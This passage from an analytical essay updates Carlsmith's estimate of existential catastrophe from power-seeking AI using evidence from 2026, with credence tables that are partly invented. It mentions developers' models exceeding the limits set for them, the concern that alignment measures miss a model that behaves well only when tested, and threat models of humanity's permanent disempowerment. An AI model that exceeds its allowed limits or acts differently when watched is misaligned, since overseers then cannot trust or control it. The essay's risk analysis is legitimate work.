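$$P(C \mid \text{APS by 2070}) = \sum_t P(\text{arrival in } t \mid \text{APS by 2070}) \times P(C \mid \text{arrival in } t)$$

As an invented example, suppose that early, middle and late arrival of the systems are equally likely and carry catastrophe risks of 14%, 7% and 3%. The average risk is 8%, but someone who learns that the systems arrived early should raise their estimate to 14%. Early arrival leaves more than 40 years in which a catastrophe would count, and less time to prepare. When Carlsmith explained his 40% for the alignment premise, he remarked that 50 years was a long time to make progress on controlling AI systems' objectives, but developers have so far had about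 five of those years.

#### Incentives

There is now direct evidence for the second premise. One of Carlsmith's reasons for doubt in 2021 was that most AI systems of the day didn't plan or lacked strategic awareness, which might have meant that economically important AI wouldn't need those abilities. Commercial use now suggests the opposite. In McKinsey's survey, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. PYMNTS describes Muse Ember, a cheap new model from Meta, as built for routine work while a larger model plans. Raising the second credence to 100% as well brings the total to about 9.9%.

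A critic could accept that people want systems that plan but deny that they want systems with strategic awareness. Drexler's supporters can add that most of these agents still do limited tasks that end.

#### Alignment and damage

The evidence on the third and fourth premises is mixed. The incidents show that two leading developers couldn't reliably keep their models within the limits they had set, which suggests safe systems are hard to build. But people discovered these incidents, and Anthropic says its latest models did as well as or better than their recent predecessors on most of its alignment measures. Those measures are reliable only to the extent that they can detect a model that behaves well because it is being tested.

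Carlsmith's 65% for the fourth premise partly reflected the chance that people would respond to warning shots, and to some extent they have. OpenAI paused some of its training more than once, and Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. But by November, Epoch was testing GPT-6.2 Astra.

#### Disempowerment

The main new evidence on the fifth premise concerns speed. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot, found that people working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. If AI also speeds up AI research, people have less time to correct mistakes. But a system that barely qualifies as APS is far from able to disempower humanity, and the people opposing it would have similar tools. Most of the risk comes from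 the systems that follow it before 2070.

The table shows how two readers who agree that APS systems have arrived could revise their views in opposite directions. The figures in the last two columns are invented.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Only the first premise granted | A reader alarmed by 2026 | A reader reassured by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible | 65% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
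| Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 98% | 98% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 40% | 60% | 35% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 75% | 40% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Total | 5.1% | 7.9% | 21% | 3.9% |

The reassured reader's overall risk estimate is lower than Carlsmith's original one, even though the first premise has come true. This is consistent if the reader thinks that the incidents did little harm and that people are learning from them.

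### The trillion-dollar threshold

Nothing in 2026 comes close to satisfying the fourth premise. Carlsmith set the threshold at $1 trillion in 2021 dollars, which is higher in today's money. Even the Chernobyl disaster, which cost about $770 billion by the estimates he used, would fall short. Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, so if the July attack had destroyed the company, the loss would have been little more than 1% of the threshold.

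The premise also requires that deployed systems cause the damage because of problems with their objectives. The OpenAI agents were in an evaluation, although Carlsmith recognised that a system might be deployed unintentionally. The total excludes losses from criminals who use AI and wages lost by people whom AI replaces.

### Granting the premise in other arguments

Beckstead's 15% is the risk of catastrophe in a world that AI has already transformed. The economic evidence shows that this hasn't happened, so the first step of his argument is still a forecast. Accepting Brockman's view that AGI is here therefore doesn't make 15% the current risk.

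Nobody has built superintelligence, so arguments that open with it have not yet been tested. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, claim that if anyone builds it with something like current methods, everyone will die. Rapid progress in 2026 makes it more likely that any superintelligence will be built with such methods.
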